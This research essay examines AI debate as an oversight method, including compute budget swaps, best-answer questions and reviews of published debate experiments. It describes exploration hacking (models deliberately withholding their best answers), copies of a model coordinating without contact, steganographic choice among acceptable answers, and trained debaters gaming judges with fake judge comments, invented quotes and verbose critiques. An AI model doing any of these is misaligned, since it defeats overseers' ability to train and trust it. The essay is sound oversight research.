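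The case for barring the stronger claim depends on how reliable the comparisons are. If a judge gets 1% of comparisons between research plans wrong, it will wrongly reject about ten in a list of 1,000 correct ones, and a verdict that depends on all 1,000 is worthless. Fragility is much less of a worry when comparing the lengths of two walking tours, because the judge only has to add up distances and will almost never make a mistake.

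The protocol also makes no use of Bob's ability to search. If he has found a better design, he can name it and have the judge compare the two. The ban is useful when Bob can't find the flaw, as in the factoring example, but wasteful when he could find a better answer with moderate effort, as Irving expected in most weak obfuscated arguments. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could get past their limit by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

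Alice might try to replace the 1,000 comparisons with a single proof that no design can beat hers, like the lower bound for the South Korean tour. But such a proof usually needs every step to be correct, so it is also fragile. Developers would do better to check such proofs by computer or with doubly-efficient debate.

Alice also can't easily make the claim sturdier by adding evidence. A majority vote over several searches for a better design would make it sturdier, but it's the wrong rule here, because if even one search finds a better design, Alice's isn't the best. Suppose there are nine separate searches, and she says that all of them found nothing. Under a majority vote, it would take five errors to reverse the conclusion, and the sensitivity would be only 9/5. Under the correct rule, one error is enough.

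### What is lost by settling for one of the best

Someone planning a holiday may only need an answer that is among the 100 best. For other questions, such a rank means very little, because it depends on what the other possible answers are. Almost any sensible tour of the South Korean bars is shorter than 90% of all possible tours, since most of those zigzag across the country. Helsgaun's first tour would be in the top tenth, but so would tours many times as long.

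If Alice chose the alternatives, she could take advantage of this by adding 900 hopeless designs to a list of 100 serious ones to get a mediocre design into the top tenth. Under the protocol, the agreed rule for combining subclaims can reject a bad breakdown of the question, so the developer could refuse padded lists. Someone would still have to decide which designs are serious, and that may be nearly as hard as choosing the best one.

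A debater can also satisfy the weaker claim with little searching. In the model where debaters draw candidates at random, a debater who draws 44 candidates has a 99% chance of finding at least one in the top tenth. If every answer in the top tenth earns the same reward, training gives the debater hardly any reason to look further.

A debater might deliberately hold back a better answer. AISI describes exploration hacking, in which a model avoids giving its best answers so that training can't reinforce them. As one remedy, it suggests letting debaters propose extensions to "correct but not maximal solutions". Bob could then win by improving on Alice's answer without showing that any of it was false.

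Accepting many answers also creates a security problem. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) warns that when many solutions satisfy the reward, an AI system may exploit its freedom to choose among them. If 100 designs for a piece of software are acceptable, a system with harmful aims could consistently pick the one that is easiest to attack later. It could also pass on hidden information through its choices, since each choice among 100 options can carry more than six bits. Pfau and Irving propose a further game between AI systems, meant to remove the advantage of choosing this way. A rule that accepted only the best answer would remove this freedom, except where several answers tied.

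The theorems about prover-estimator debate guarantee nothing for questions with no perfect answer. AISI has suggested that researchers could instead try to prove that a debater gives its genuine best guess, which is a weaker requirement than being correct. This goal would suit a debater that says "this is the best I have found", but nobody has yet settled on a formal definition of honesty that would make such a proof possible.

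## How much extra search it takes to find a better answer

The budget swap assumes that if a better answer exists, a moderately larger budget is usually enough to find it. If finding it would take far more search than either budget allows, the verdict doesn't change, and the current answer looks settled even though a better one exists.

### When better answers are common and when they are rare

Suppose Alice and Bob both know a published design, and a fraction p of all possible designs are better. Each debater draws designs at random, hoping to improve on it. The chance that n draws include at least one better design is

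1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is small, the chance of finding a better design reaches 95% after about 3/p draws. (The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, because the chance of missing has to fall to one in 20.) That is about 300 draws if 1% of designs are better, and about three trillion if only one in a trillion is. At one cent a draw, those searches would cost $3 and $30 billion.

The table shows what happens when one debater makes 100 draws and the other makes 1,000:

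| Share of designs that are better | Draws needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 100 draws find one | Chance that 1,000 draws find one | Chance that only the larger search finds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 63% | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10% | 63% | 57% |
| One in a million | 3 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One in a trillion | 3 trillion | One in 10 billion | One in a billion | One in a billion |

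When 1% of designs are better than the published one, both debaters often find an improvement, and the judge has to compare the two. When only one in a trillion is better, both debaters almost always propose the published design, so they have nothing to argue about. A developer could then repeat the budget swap a hundred times without seeing any sign that a better design exists.

If at least 0.3% of designs were better than the published one, 1,000 draws would find a better one at least 95% of the time. If the developer's 1,000 draws find none, that is fairly good evidence that the published design is in the top 0.3%. But if there are 10¹⁵ possible designs, three trillion could still be better.

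In the earlier model, both debaters searched at random, and the one with ten times the budget won 91% of the time, however large both budgets were. On average, a fraction 1/(n + 1) of candidates are better than the best of n random draws. If Alice found her answer in 100 draws, about 1% of designs are better, and Bob will probably find one of them in 1,000 draws. Better answers can be much rarer if Alice's answer came from a source other than random search, such as decades of work by engineers, or if nearly all candidates are equally useless, so that a search finds nothing worth offering until it succeeds.

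Even in the random-draw model, a long stretch without progress is weak evidence that a search is finished. Better candidates never run out in this model, yet the best of the first 1,000 draws has a 50% chance of still being the best after 2,000 draws and a 10% chance after 10,000.

### Puzzles with nothing between failure and success

In most real searches, a near miss helps the searcher find something better, so the search isn't random. A lock with twelve dials of ten digits each has a trillion combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, anyone can open the lock in at most 120 tries. If the dials are silent, no method is better than trying combinations one by one.

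Proof-of-work puzzles are like the silent lock. Bitcoin uses them so that adding entries to its ledger takes a lot of computation. They use a cryptographic hash function, a program that scrambles any input into a string of zeros and ones that looks random. The puzzle gives a starting text x and asks for a number w such that scrambling x and w together produces a string beginning with, say, 40 zeros. A computer can check a proposed w almost instantly, but only about one number in a trillion works, and finding one that gives 39 zeros doesn't help find one that gives 40.

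Suppose Alice claims that none of the first ten trillion numbers solves the puzzle. Bob can calculate that she is almost certainly wrong, because about nine of them should solve it. But to prove her wrong, he has to find one of those numbers. His chance of finding one is about one in a million with a million guesses, and about one in 100,000 with ten million. So Alice will very likely win both runs of a budget swap, as she would in the factoring example.

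The gap disappears if the question asks for the number that gives the most zeros. A thousand guesses will typically find about 10 zeros and ten thousand about 13, so the debater with the larger budget usually has the better answer. Developers may sometimes be able to make the same change to practical questions. For example, two debaters can make progress toward the lightest bridge design even if neither can find one that weighs less than an ambitious target.

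### Planting an answer to test the debater

When a debater finds no better answer, the judge wants to know what the debater's search could have found. One test is the planted problem from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, where Bob gives Alice a problem whose solution he already knows. The test works only if Alice can't tell the planted problem from a real one.

The post builds the test into a debate as follows:

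1. Alice writes out her argument.
2. Bob either attacks one of its steps or gives a planted problem to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate.
3. If the copy can't answer, Bob may make the planted problem the subject of the debate. He has the solution, so he can catch Alice if she lies about it.
4. If the copy does answer, Bob has to go back and attack a step in Alice's original argument.

The fourth rule means that Bob gains nothing by planting problems that Alice really can solve.

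Bob can't plant a solution in the proof-of-work puzzle above without solving it himself. In a related puzzle, the target output can be any string, and the task is to find the w that produces it. Bob can choose x and w at random, run the function, and announce the output as the target. He then knows an answer that anyone else would need a very long search to find.

The post suggests that planting works when Bob is free to choose the output. He has similar freedom in the planted clique problem and in satisfiability puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that meet a long list of conditions. Bob can pick the values first, then write conditions to fit them.

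The researchers looked for a general rule about which problems allow this. One candidate would have made planting easy, but it required debaters to solve the reverse of each problem as well. For example, a computer can quickly check whether a network contains a route between two points that is no longer than a given length, but nobody knows a quick way to check whether a large network contains one that exceeds that length and visits no point twice. The rule was therefore too demanding for debaters with limited compute.

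The bigger obstacle was that nobody could usefully state when a planted problem is as hard as the real one. A copy of Alice might notice that Bob had chosen his primes in a slightly unusual way and refuse to answer only that problem. The researchers said they couldn't make the protocol work and had found a different one with better properties.

Planted answers could still help a developer interpret a budget swap. Suppose a debater with a certain budget finds 19 of 20 hidden designs, each much better than the published one. If it then fails to improve on an answer to a real question, that failure is more informative than the same failure by a debater that found only two of the designs. But hidden designs written by a person or another model may be easier to find than improvements nobody has thought of, which would make the comparison less reliable.

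### A record that stood for 18 years

The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows how misleading a long-standing record can be. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians are especially interested in its rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. On a curve of rank 1, they can construct infinitely many rational points from a single one by drawing lines. On a curve of rank 2, they need two independent starting points, and so on.

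Mathematicians took more than 18 years to get from elliptic curves of rank 28 to rank 29, which they reached in August 2024. Two years later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31. Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* (2026) that this took only a few days and a relatively simple prompt. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard dates the first, *curve #273*, to 20 August 2026 and the second, *curve #302*, to 23 August.

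That record lasted less than two months. On 17 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on a social network for mathematicians that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had found a curve of rank at least 32, the only known example. The AI-assisted searches used a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

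Anyone can check these records. *Rank ≥ 32*, a page on the mathematician Andrej Dujella's website, lists 32 points on the newest curve. A computer can confirm that each point satisfies the curve's equation, then calculate the regulator, which would be zero if the points weren't independent.

Checking that the record can't be beaten is harder. Mathematicians can show that this curve has rank exactly 32 if they assume two standard conjectures, the generalised Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, but this doesn't rule out another curve with a higher rank. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. If they don't, no curve has the highest rank, and a debater who defends any particular curve as the best is wrong.

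A budget swap between copies of one model can't show what a better model would find with the same budget. If two teams looking for a curve that beat rank 28 had done a budget swap in 2015, one with ten times the computers of the other, both might well have failed. The developer would then have seen a stable verdict in favour of a curve that is now four ranks behind the record. The technique behind the later records was already nine years old in 2015, but more computation may not have been the main thing missing, since the searches in August 2026 also had a new model and two people who knew the subject well.

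### What longer searches have found

On some open-ended tasks, a few more days of work make a large difference. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs in which 18 AI models worked on their own to speed up the training of a small language model. They did this by improving its optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers as it learns. Lower scores are better. The site also reports how much of the gap to the human record each model closed, and those percentages imply a starting score of about 3,290 and a human record of about 2,600. The shares after 24 hours in this table follow from the same figures:

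| Model | Score after 24 hours | Best score | Length of search | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 41%, then 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 36%, then 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 19%, then 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 days | 25%, then 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 days | 7%, then 8% |

If two copies of Fable 5 debated which optimizer was best, and one had a day to search and the other had nearly nine days, the copy with more time would have a much better answer. This is the situation Irving had in mind. Giving Muse Spark 1.1 almost four times as long improved the score by only eight points, and two runs of the same length might differ by that much.

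The slower models also show why a flat curve is poor evidence that an answer is the best. Sonnet 5 gained just 15 points on its second day, even though people had already found an optimizer about 500 points better. A developer who watched only Sonnet 5 might have concluded that little improvement remained. The human record, like a planted answer, shows how much the search missed. For a new contract or research plan, the developer usually has no such record.

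These figures aren't a controlled measurement of how quality grows with compute, because the models ran for different lengths of time and the table gives each one's best result rather than its average. The agents could also test each new optimizer by training with it, which always showed whether they were making progress. An agent that revises a contract for nine days gets no such score and may not detect when its changes stop helping.

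Short searches can be enough when a model is good at the task. In Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), 16 language models played a programming puzzle game whose players had spent a decade improving their solutions. The game scores each program on how many cycles it takes to run, how many processors it uses and how many instructions it contains. A program that is better on one measure may be worse on another, so most puzzles have a set of unbeaten compromises rather than a single best program. Each model got one attempt of 10 to 45 minutes at each of 55 puzzles and could not see the players' leaderboard.

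The models found 133 new unbeaten compromises on 18 of the puzzles, including three programs that ran in fewer cycles than any before. Within days, human players had studied these programs and improved on most of them. A developer who had assumed the players' old solutions were the best because they had lasted so long would have been wrong on about a third of the puzzles, and one who then assumed the same of the models' new records would soon have been wrong again. On the other 37 puzzles, no model improved on the players' results. Some of those solutions may be impossible to improve, but a failed 45-minute search is little evidence of that.

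In these examples, whoever improved on a record often started from it. The players built on the models' programs, and Helsgaun had merged many good tours into a better one. A budget swap in which both debaters start from nothing may therefore underestimate how easily someone could improve the winning answer. The developer could instead give a fresh copy of the model that answer and the larger budget, and reward it for finding a better one.

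### Debaters that don't use their budgets

All of this assumes that debaters try to find better answers. A model may stop searching early because it has run out of ideas or mistaken an incomplete search for a finished one. It may also hold back its best answers on purpose so that training can't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. For example, it might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it.

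If Alice and Bob are copies of a model that does this, both may avoid the same answer. Neither would then name a better design, even if 1% of the available designs are better and a thousand attempts should find one. The budget swap would give a stable verdict, just as it would if no better design existed.

Debate gives Bob a reason not to cooperate, since he would win by naming the design. But a model willing to give up reward now to avoid being changed by training could have that motive in both roles. The copies wouldn't need to communicate, because they would reason alike. UK AISI raises a similar worry that separate runs of one deployed agent might coordinate without contact because they come from the same underlying system.

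UK AISI's 2025 safety case sketch, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, depends on ruling out exploration hacking. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, in this case an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, then sends back a paper. Its work is judged through debate during both training and use, including on whether a given action is "the right next action for answering this research question". That is a best-answer question, and the agent could answer it badly without saying anything false about the action it recommends.

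The sketch needs training to end with both debaters playing close to their best possible strategies. Its argument for this has three parts:

1. Good strategies exist that models with realistic amounts of compute can carry out.
2. Training has settled down, so that further training brings little improvement.
3. The strategies it has settled on are close to the best ones overall, and not just better than slight variations on them.

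Exploration hacking threatens the third part, because training can look finished even if the debaters never tried the best strategies. Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. They don't know how to get this evidence and call its absence a major gap. They also say their reason for treating exploration hacking as the main danger is "mostly a hunch". Training might instead get stuck on mediocre strategies without the model intending it. They set aside the possibility that the model manipulates the training process more directly, because they assume it isn't extremely superhuman.

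For best-answer questions, detecting that the debaters missed a better answer matters more than knowing why they missed it. One early idea in the sketch is to sample many answers from a model that developers trust and keep the best one. Suppose the trusted model has a 1% chance of finding a better design on each attempt, so that 300 attempts find one about 95% of the time. If a more capable model makes 300 attempts at each of ten similar questions and never finds a better design, it is either bad at this kind of search or holding back. The test only sets a minimum for the stronger model's performance, though, because it can't detect whether that model is hiding a design that the trusted model would never have found.

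A developer could also keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't leaving better strategies unused. But if Bob began as a copy of Alice, he may avoid the same answers that she does, and more training won't help if he never tries them. The developer could instead use a model with a different origin as Bob, but a budget swap would then compare two models as well as two budgets.

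## Whether extra compute helps the better answer or the better persuader

A debater can spend extra compute on persuasion as well as on search, so one with a mediocre dam design and a polished speech might beat one with a better design and a hurried speech. If the debater with the larger budget wins both runs of a budget swap, the developer can't conclude from this alone that more search finds better answers, because the extra compute may have gone into persuasion.

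### Why win rates can't separate search from persuasion

The random-draw model can include persuasion. Suppose each candidate has a true quality and a surface appeal unrelated to it, such as a confident tone or a long list of citations. The judge's impression is the sum of the two. Each debater offers its most impressive candidate, and the judge picks the more impressive one.

With 10 draws for Alice and 100 for Bob, Bob still wins 91% of the time, whatever impresses the judge. But Bob's answer may not be better than Alice's. If quality and appeal both follow bell curves, the results are roughly:

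| How much appeal varies between candidates | Bob wins | Bob's answer is really better |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 91% |
| As much as quality | 91% | 73% |
| Three times as much as quality | 91% | 59% |
| Appeal is all the judge notices | 91% | 50% |

The developer would see the same verdicts in every row. Half of the improvement the judge perceives is real in the second row, and a tenth is real in the third.

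The developer could separate the two effects by fixing the answers before the debate. Alice searches with the smaller budget and Bob with the larger one, and each writes down an answer. They then debate those answers twice, and each debater gets extra compute to prepare arguments in one of the debates. If Bob's answer wins both times, the extra preparation didn't decide the outcome, but if the debater with the extra compute wins each time, it probably did. One answer could still win because it sounds better, so the developer would also need some questions where the quality of the answers is known.

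### Early experiments with more persuasive debaters

Researchers first asked whether debate still favours the truth when both sides get more persuasive. They compared each debater's win rate with judge accuracy, which *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* defines as how often the judge picks the right answer when two copies of the same debater argue.

Most experiments before 2025 used the QuALITY reading-comprehension questions. In the usual setup, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read the story and the judge hasn't. The debaters can support their claims with quotes that the judge knows are genuine. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

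Khan, Hughes and colleagues used this arrangement in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They strengthened debaters by sampling several arguments and keeping the one a judge model rated most persuasive, then played the debaters against each other. Judge accuracy rose as the debaters got better at winning, although nobody had rewarded them for being right. But in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. With stronger judges, accuracy in debate reached 75.6%, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge.

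The quotes may explain much of this. A debater who samples more arguments is more likely to find a decisive passage, and the story usually contains more such passages for the right answer. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer has no opponent who could respond with quotes from the story.

Khan and colleagues also repeated the matches with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges and got different win rates, ratings and accuracies with each. A debater's persuasiveness therefore depends partly on the judge.

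In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and images where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. They asked a language model to choose the most persuasive argument. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and Carro and colleagues note that debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

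In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters using QuALITY and assigned each one the wrong answer half the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that this training improved judge accuracy by about 4%.

In the QuALITY experiments, the debaters argued for assigned answers, so extra sampling or training could improve only their arguments. It is mildly encouraging that this helped the correct answer. But both debaters became stronger together, rather than one at a time as in a budget swap.

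### Measuring how much the truth pays

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. A judge who always believed the answer an AI system picked would be very accurate on easy questions, because current models usually get those right. But nothing would stop a model from lying.

They propose the agent score difference instead. The experimenters run the same question twice with the same debater, once defending the true answer and once defending the false one. If the judge gives the debater's answer a probability of p₁ in the first run and p₀ in the second, then

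agent score difference = log p₁ − log p₀.

If the judge believes the debater with probability 0.8 when it tells the truth and 0.6 when it lies, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. They do when identical debaters speak simultaneously, since both runs then produce the same transcript. In that case, the measure is equivalent to a score for the judge's accuracy.

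When debaters have unequal compute budgets, judge accuracy alone may not show how much the larger budget affects who wins. Suppose the better answer wins 60% of the time whoever defends it. In a second case, it wins 90% of the time when its defender has the larger budget and 30% when its defender has the smaller one. If each debater defends the better answer equally often, judge accuracy is 60% in both cases. But in the second case, a debater gains 60 percentage points in win rate from having the larger budget and only 20 from having the better answer.

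The score difference suits this problem because only the answer changes while the debater stays the same. An experimenter can then keep the answer the same, change the compute budget, and compare the effect of the budget with the effect of the answer. Best-answer questions would need quality ratings in place of true and false, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say their framework could use them.

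They tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems with plausible wrong answers. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and some of the debaters had calculators. The scores below use a version of the measure that runs from −2 to 2:

| Method | Average score difference |
|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| The judge reads one argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
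| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

On this scale, the best debate result means the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 86%, compared with 81% when it answered alone. Debate therefore made honesty only slightly more rewarding. Consultancy made it much less rewarding, apparently because the judge was easier to mislead once it could ask the consultant questions.

Debaters that earned higher scores overall also gained more from telling the truth, which agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding. But the same trend was steeper when the judge read a single one-sided argument, so having an opponent may not be the cause. The trend is based on only five debaters.

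### Giving one side more attempts

The Elo system, used for chess ratings, is a common way to express unequal strength. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In the random-draw model, a debater with ten times its opponent's compute budget has the same odds.

*Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares debate with three other games in which one system oversees another: the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues, oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other games at the same Elo gap, but it succeeded less often in all four as the overseen system got stronger. These gaps are between systems of different strength, whereas a budget swap gives copies of one system different amounts of time.

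*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, comes closest to an experiment with unequal thinking budgets. It varied the number of attempts on each side separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500. A weaker model then estimated from each exchange how likely the solution was to be correct.

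The researchers calculated what would happen if the proposer picked the most convincing of up to 20 solutions and the critic picked the most damaging of up to 10 critiques. On ten programming questions without a critic, the proposer won more often with extra attempts but was right less often. On visual puzzles, extra attempts raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy on the programming questions, but giving that critic ten attempts instead of one made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy.

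Despite that average, a critic with more attempts did help on half of the programming questions, usually because it found a specific input on which the program failed. One question asked for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single worked example. In one critique, the critic tried several small cases, wrongly concluded that the formula matched them all, and left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. In a more persuasive critique, the critic tried a network with two points joined to a centre, where the formula gives 6 steps, and said the right answer was 4. That critique reduced the proposer's chance to zero.

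The right answer is 5, because the walk reaches one point in a single step and then needs four more, on average, to reach the other. The critique was right that the formula fails, but it relied on a wrong calculation, which the judge accepted completely. The same confident error could have led the judge to reject a correct formula.

According to a later comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques from the critic's extra attempts helped a great deal, but picking the single most damaging critique helped very little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. Extra compute for the critic therefore helped most when it made the judge's estimate steadier, and a debater trying to win has no reason to use it that way.

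Arcadia Alignment also let the proposer think for longer, enough to match the length of a full debate. This raised its accuracy on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Longer thinking seems to have produced better answers, while choosing among more attempts on programming questions produced more persuasive ones. A developer running a budget swap could therefore get different results depending on how the debaters are allowed to use the extra compute.

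The critics had no private thinking time because it would have cost too much. They often listed several supposed flaws, withdrew them one by one, and had lost the judge's trust by the time they reached a real one. A critic who could think first might have discarded the false alarms, so the experiment probably understates what more compute could do for an honest opponent. The experiment also covered only 28 questions, and the researchers say they can't rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

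### When a stronger critic helps the judge

A critic can help only if it knows something the judge doesn't. Elasky and colleagues tested this with five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The judge had to decide whether the proposer's solution was correct. The score in the table averages how well the judge recognised correct solutions and wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

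| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7 to 14, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0 |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, while in the other two they were about equally good. Model size alone doesn't explain this difference, since gpt-oss-120B is much larger than its judge.

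The judges in the successful pairs nearly always worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy. Once a critic had spoken, it did so for only 16% to 31%, and otherwise summarised what the critic had said instead of checking it.

On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues doubled the compute for consultancy by adding a second consultant, but it still did worse than debate, which has an independent critic. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

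This favours a budget swap if the extra compute makes the critic better at recognising mistakes. But in the successful pairs the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own, which suggests that the judge largely adopted the critic's view. Such a judge will do well when the critic is honest and better informed than the judge. Elasky and colleagues didn't train their critics to win, so they couldn't test what happens when a critic learns to exploit that reliance.

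*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, updated in June 2026 with a mathematics task) describes the condition as a capability threshold that the judge must exceed. With so few pairs, it is hard to tell whether the judge's ability or the critic's lead over the judge matters more.

### What training rewards

Training involves far more compute than any single debate, and a debater can carry what it learns into every later one. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. They compared three sources of reward:

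| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| A program compares the answer with the known one | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, and its accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. This stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

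Without a critic, the model learned to write comments in its solutions that posed as the judge's or an opponent's. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of cases. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, these tricks didn't take hold, though the model still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

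When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long ones. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this, although at 150 words the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes still dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They acknowledge that a word limit can keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

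One side could produce more text, and it won more often whether or not it was right. A similar failure would ruin a budget swap. A developer running a swap could give the debaters different search times but limit their speeches to the same length. This would block the simplest way to turn compute into persuasion, although a debater could still use the extra time to write a more misleading 150-word speech.

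When the judge was even weaker, unable to reason before answering and limited to responses under 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Adding rounds for the proposer to rebut the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of ordinary debate with the standard judge, even though the rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations against the critic.

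### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose there too, but the judge got worse as the critic learned to make spurious objections. In a longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with a correct solution at first, then condemned it in the last statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and the experimenters had cut its reasoning short to leave room for improvement.

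It may seem odd that answers can improve while verdicts get worse. Suppose that 80% of the proposer's solutions are correct, and that an aggressive critic defeats most of them anyway. Correct solutions win 20% of the time and wrong ones win 5%. The judge is then right in only 35% of debates:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.35.

A correct solution is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training pushes the proposer towards correct solutions. This advantage would show up in the score difference but not in judge accuracy. Arcadia Alignment makes the same general point, that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

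A developer who wants a verdict on a single dam can't rely on averages. A judge who is right 35% of the time may be good enough to train a model but useless for deciding a budget swap. Evidence that debate training improves answers therefore doesn't show that anyone should trust the verdict when two trained debaters disagree.

The training results also differ on how strong the opponent has to be. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, a critic that was only given instructions did about as well as one that chose its best attempt. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn during training was no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Both could be right, because picking the best of 20 solutions gives few chances to find what a fixed critic overlooks, whereas a model in training has thousands.

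### Why persuasion may be easier to learn

Other results from Kenton and colleagues suggest that models pick up persuasion more readily than mathematics. When they trained models on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from known answers did much worse on new problems than on practised ones. The gap in rewards was much smaller for the model that learned from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, so a trick that works once will probably work again, whereas mathematical skills differ from one question to the next.

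They also trained a critic with access to the right answers. When they rewarded it for saying whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could often recognise the truth but struggled to convey it, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or reluctant to change its mind. Extra compute that helps an honest debater find a better answer could similarly be wasted if the debater can't convince the judge.

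In another of their tests, which was closer to a best-answer question, the judge saw two solutions instead of one and picked the better. They hoped that a correct solution would expose an incorrect one beside it, as people also hope when they let rival answers compete. But the model learned to exploit the judge faster than before, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This suggests that putting two answers side by side isn't enough to prevent exploitation. It doesn't show that a full debate between rival answers would fail, since the run was preliminary and neither solution came with a critique of the other.

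When Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, training did at least gradually override the instruction, and the proposer's accuracy recovered to about the same peak. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Mathematics may be unusually favourable here, because a wrong answer to a competition problem has few good arguments behind it, while a second-best research plan may have many.

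### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

Lechner and colleagues studied what debaters can learn in principle when they don't know how the judge decides. Their model works as follows:

1. The debaters receive a yes-or-no question.
2. One of them, the proposer, predicts the answer.
3. They debate, and the judge gives a verdict.
4. The debaters learn the verdict but never the true answer, and move on to the next question.

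At the start, they know only that the judge is one of a set of possible judges, and they have to work out from the verdicts what this judge accepts. Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong predictions the proposer makes along the way.

The usual theory of debate assumes that both debaters already know how the judge decides, in which case a proposer who tries to win every debate will always give the right answer. This is no longer guaranteed when the debaters still have to learn about the judge. Lechner and colleagues therefore also consider debaters who cooperate by choosing arguments that both lead the judge to the right conclusion and help the debaters learn about the judge. This gave them cases where debaters succeed if they cooperate but fail if they oppose each other.

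Their result about faulty verdicts is directly relevant to extra training. In ordinary online learning, a learner receives an answer after each prediction, and here k of those answers are wrong. For many problems, some method makes close to k mistakes over a long run. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the error rate of a learner using that method eventually approaches 1%.

When a learner is trained through debate, the judge's errors can lead to many more mistakes by the learner. On some problems, the learner's mistakes grow in proportion to d × k, where d is the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge and k is the number of debates the judge gets wrong. If d is 10 and the judge errs in 100 of 10,000 debates, d × k is 1,000, so the learner's error rate could be around 10%, compared with 1% for the judge.

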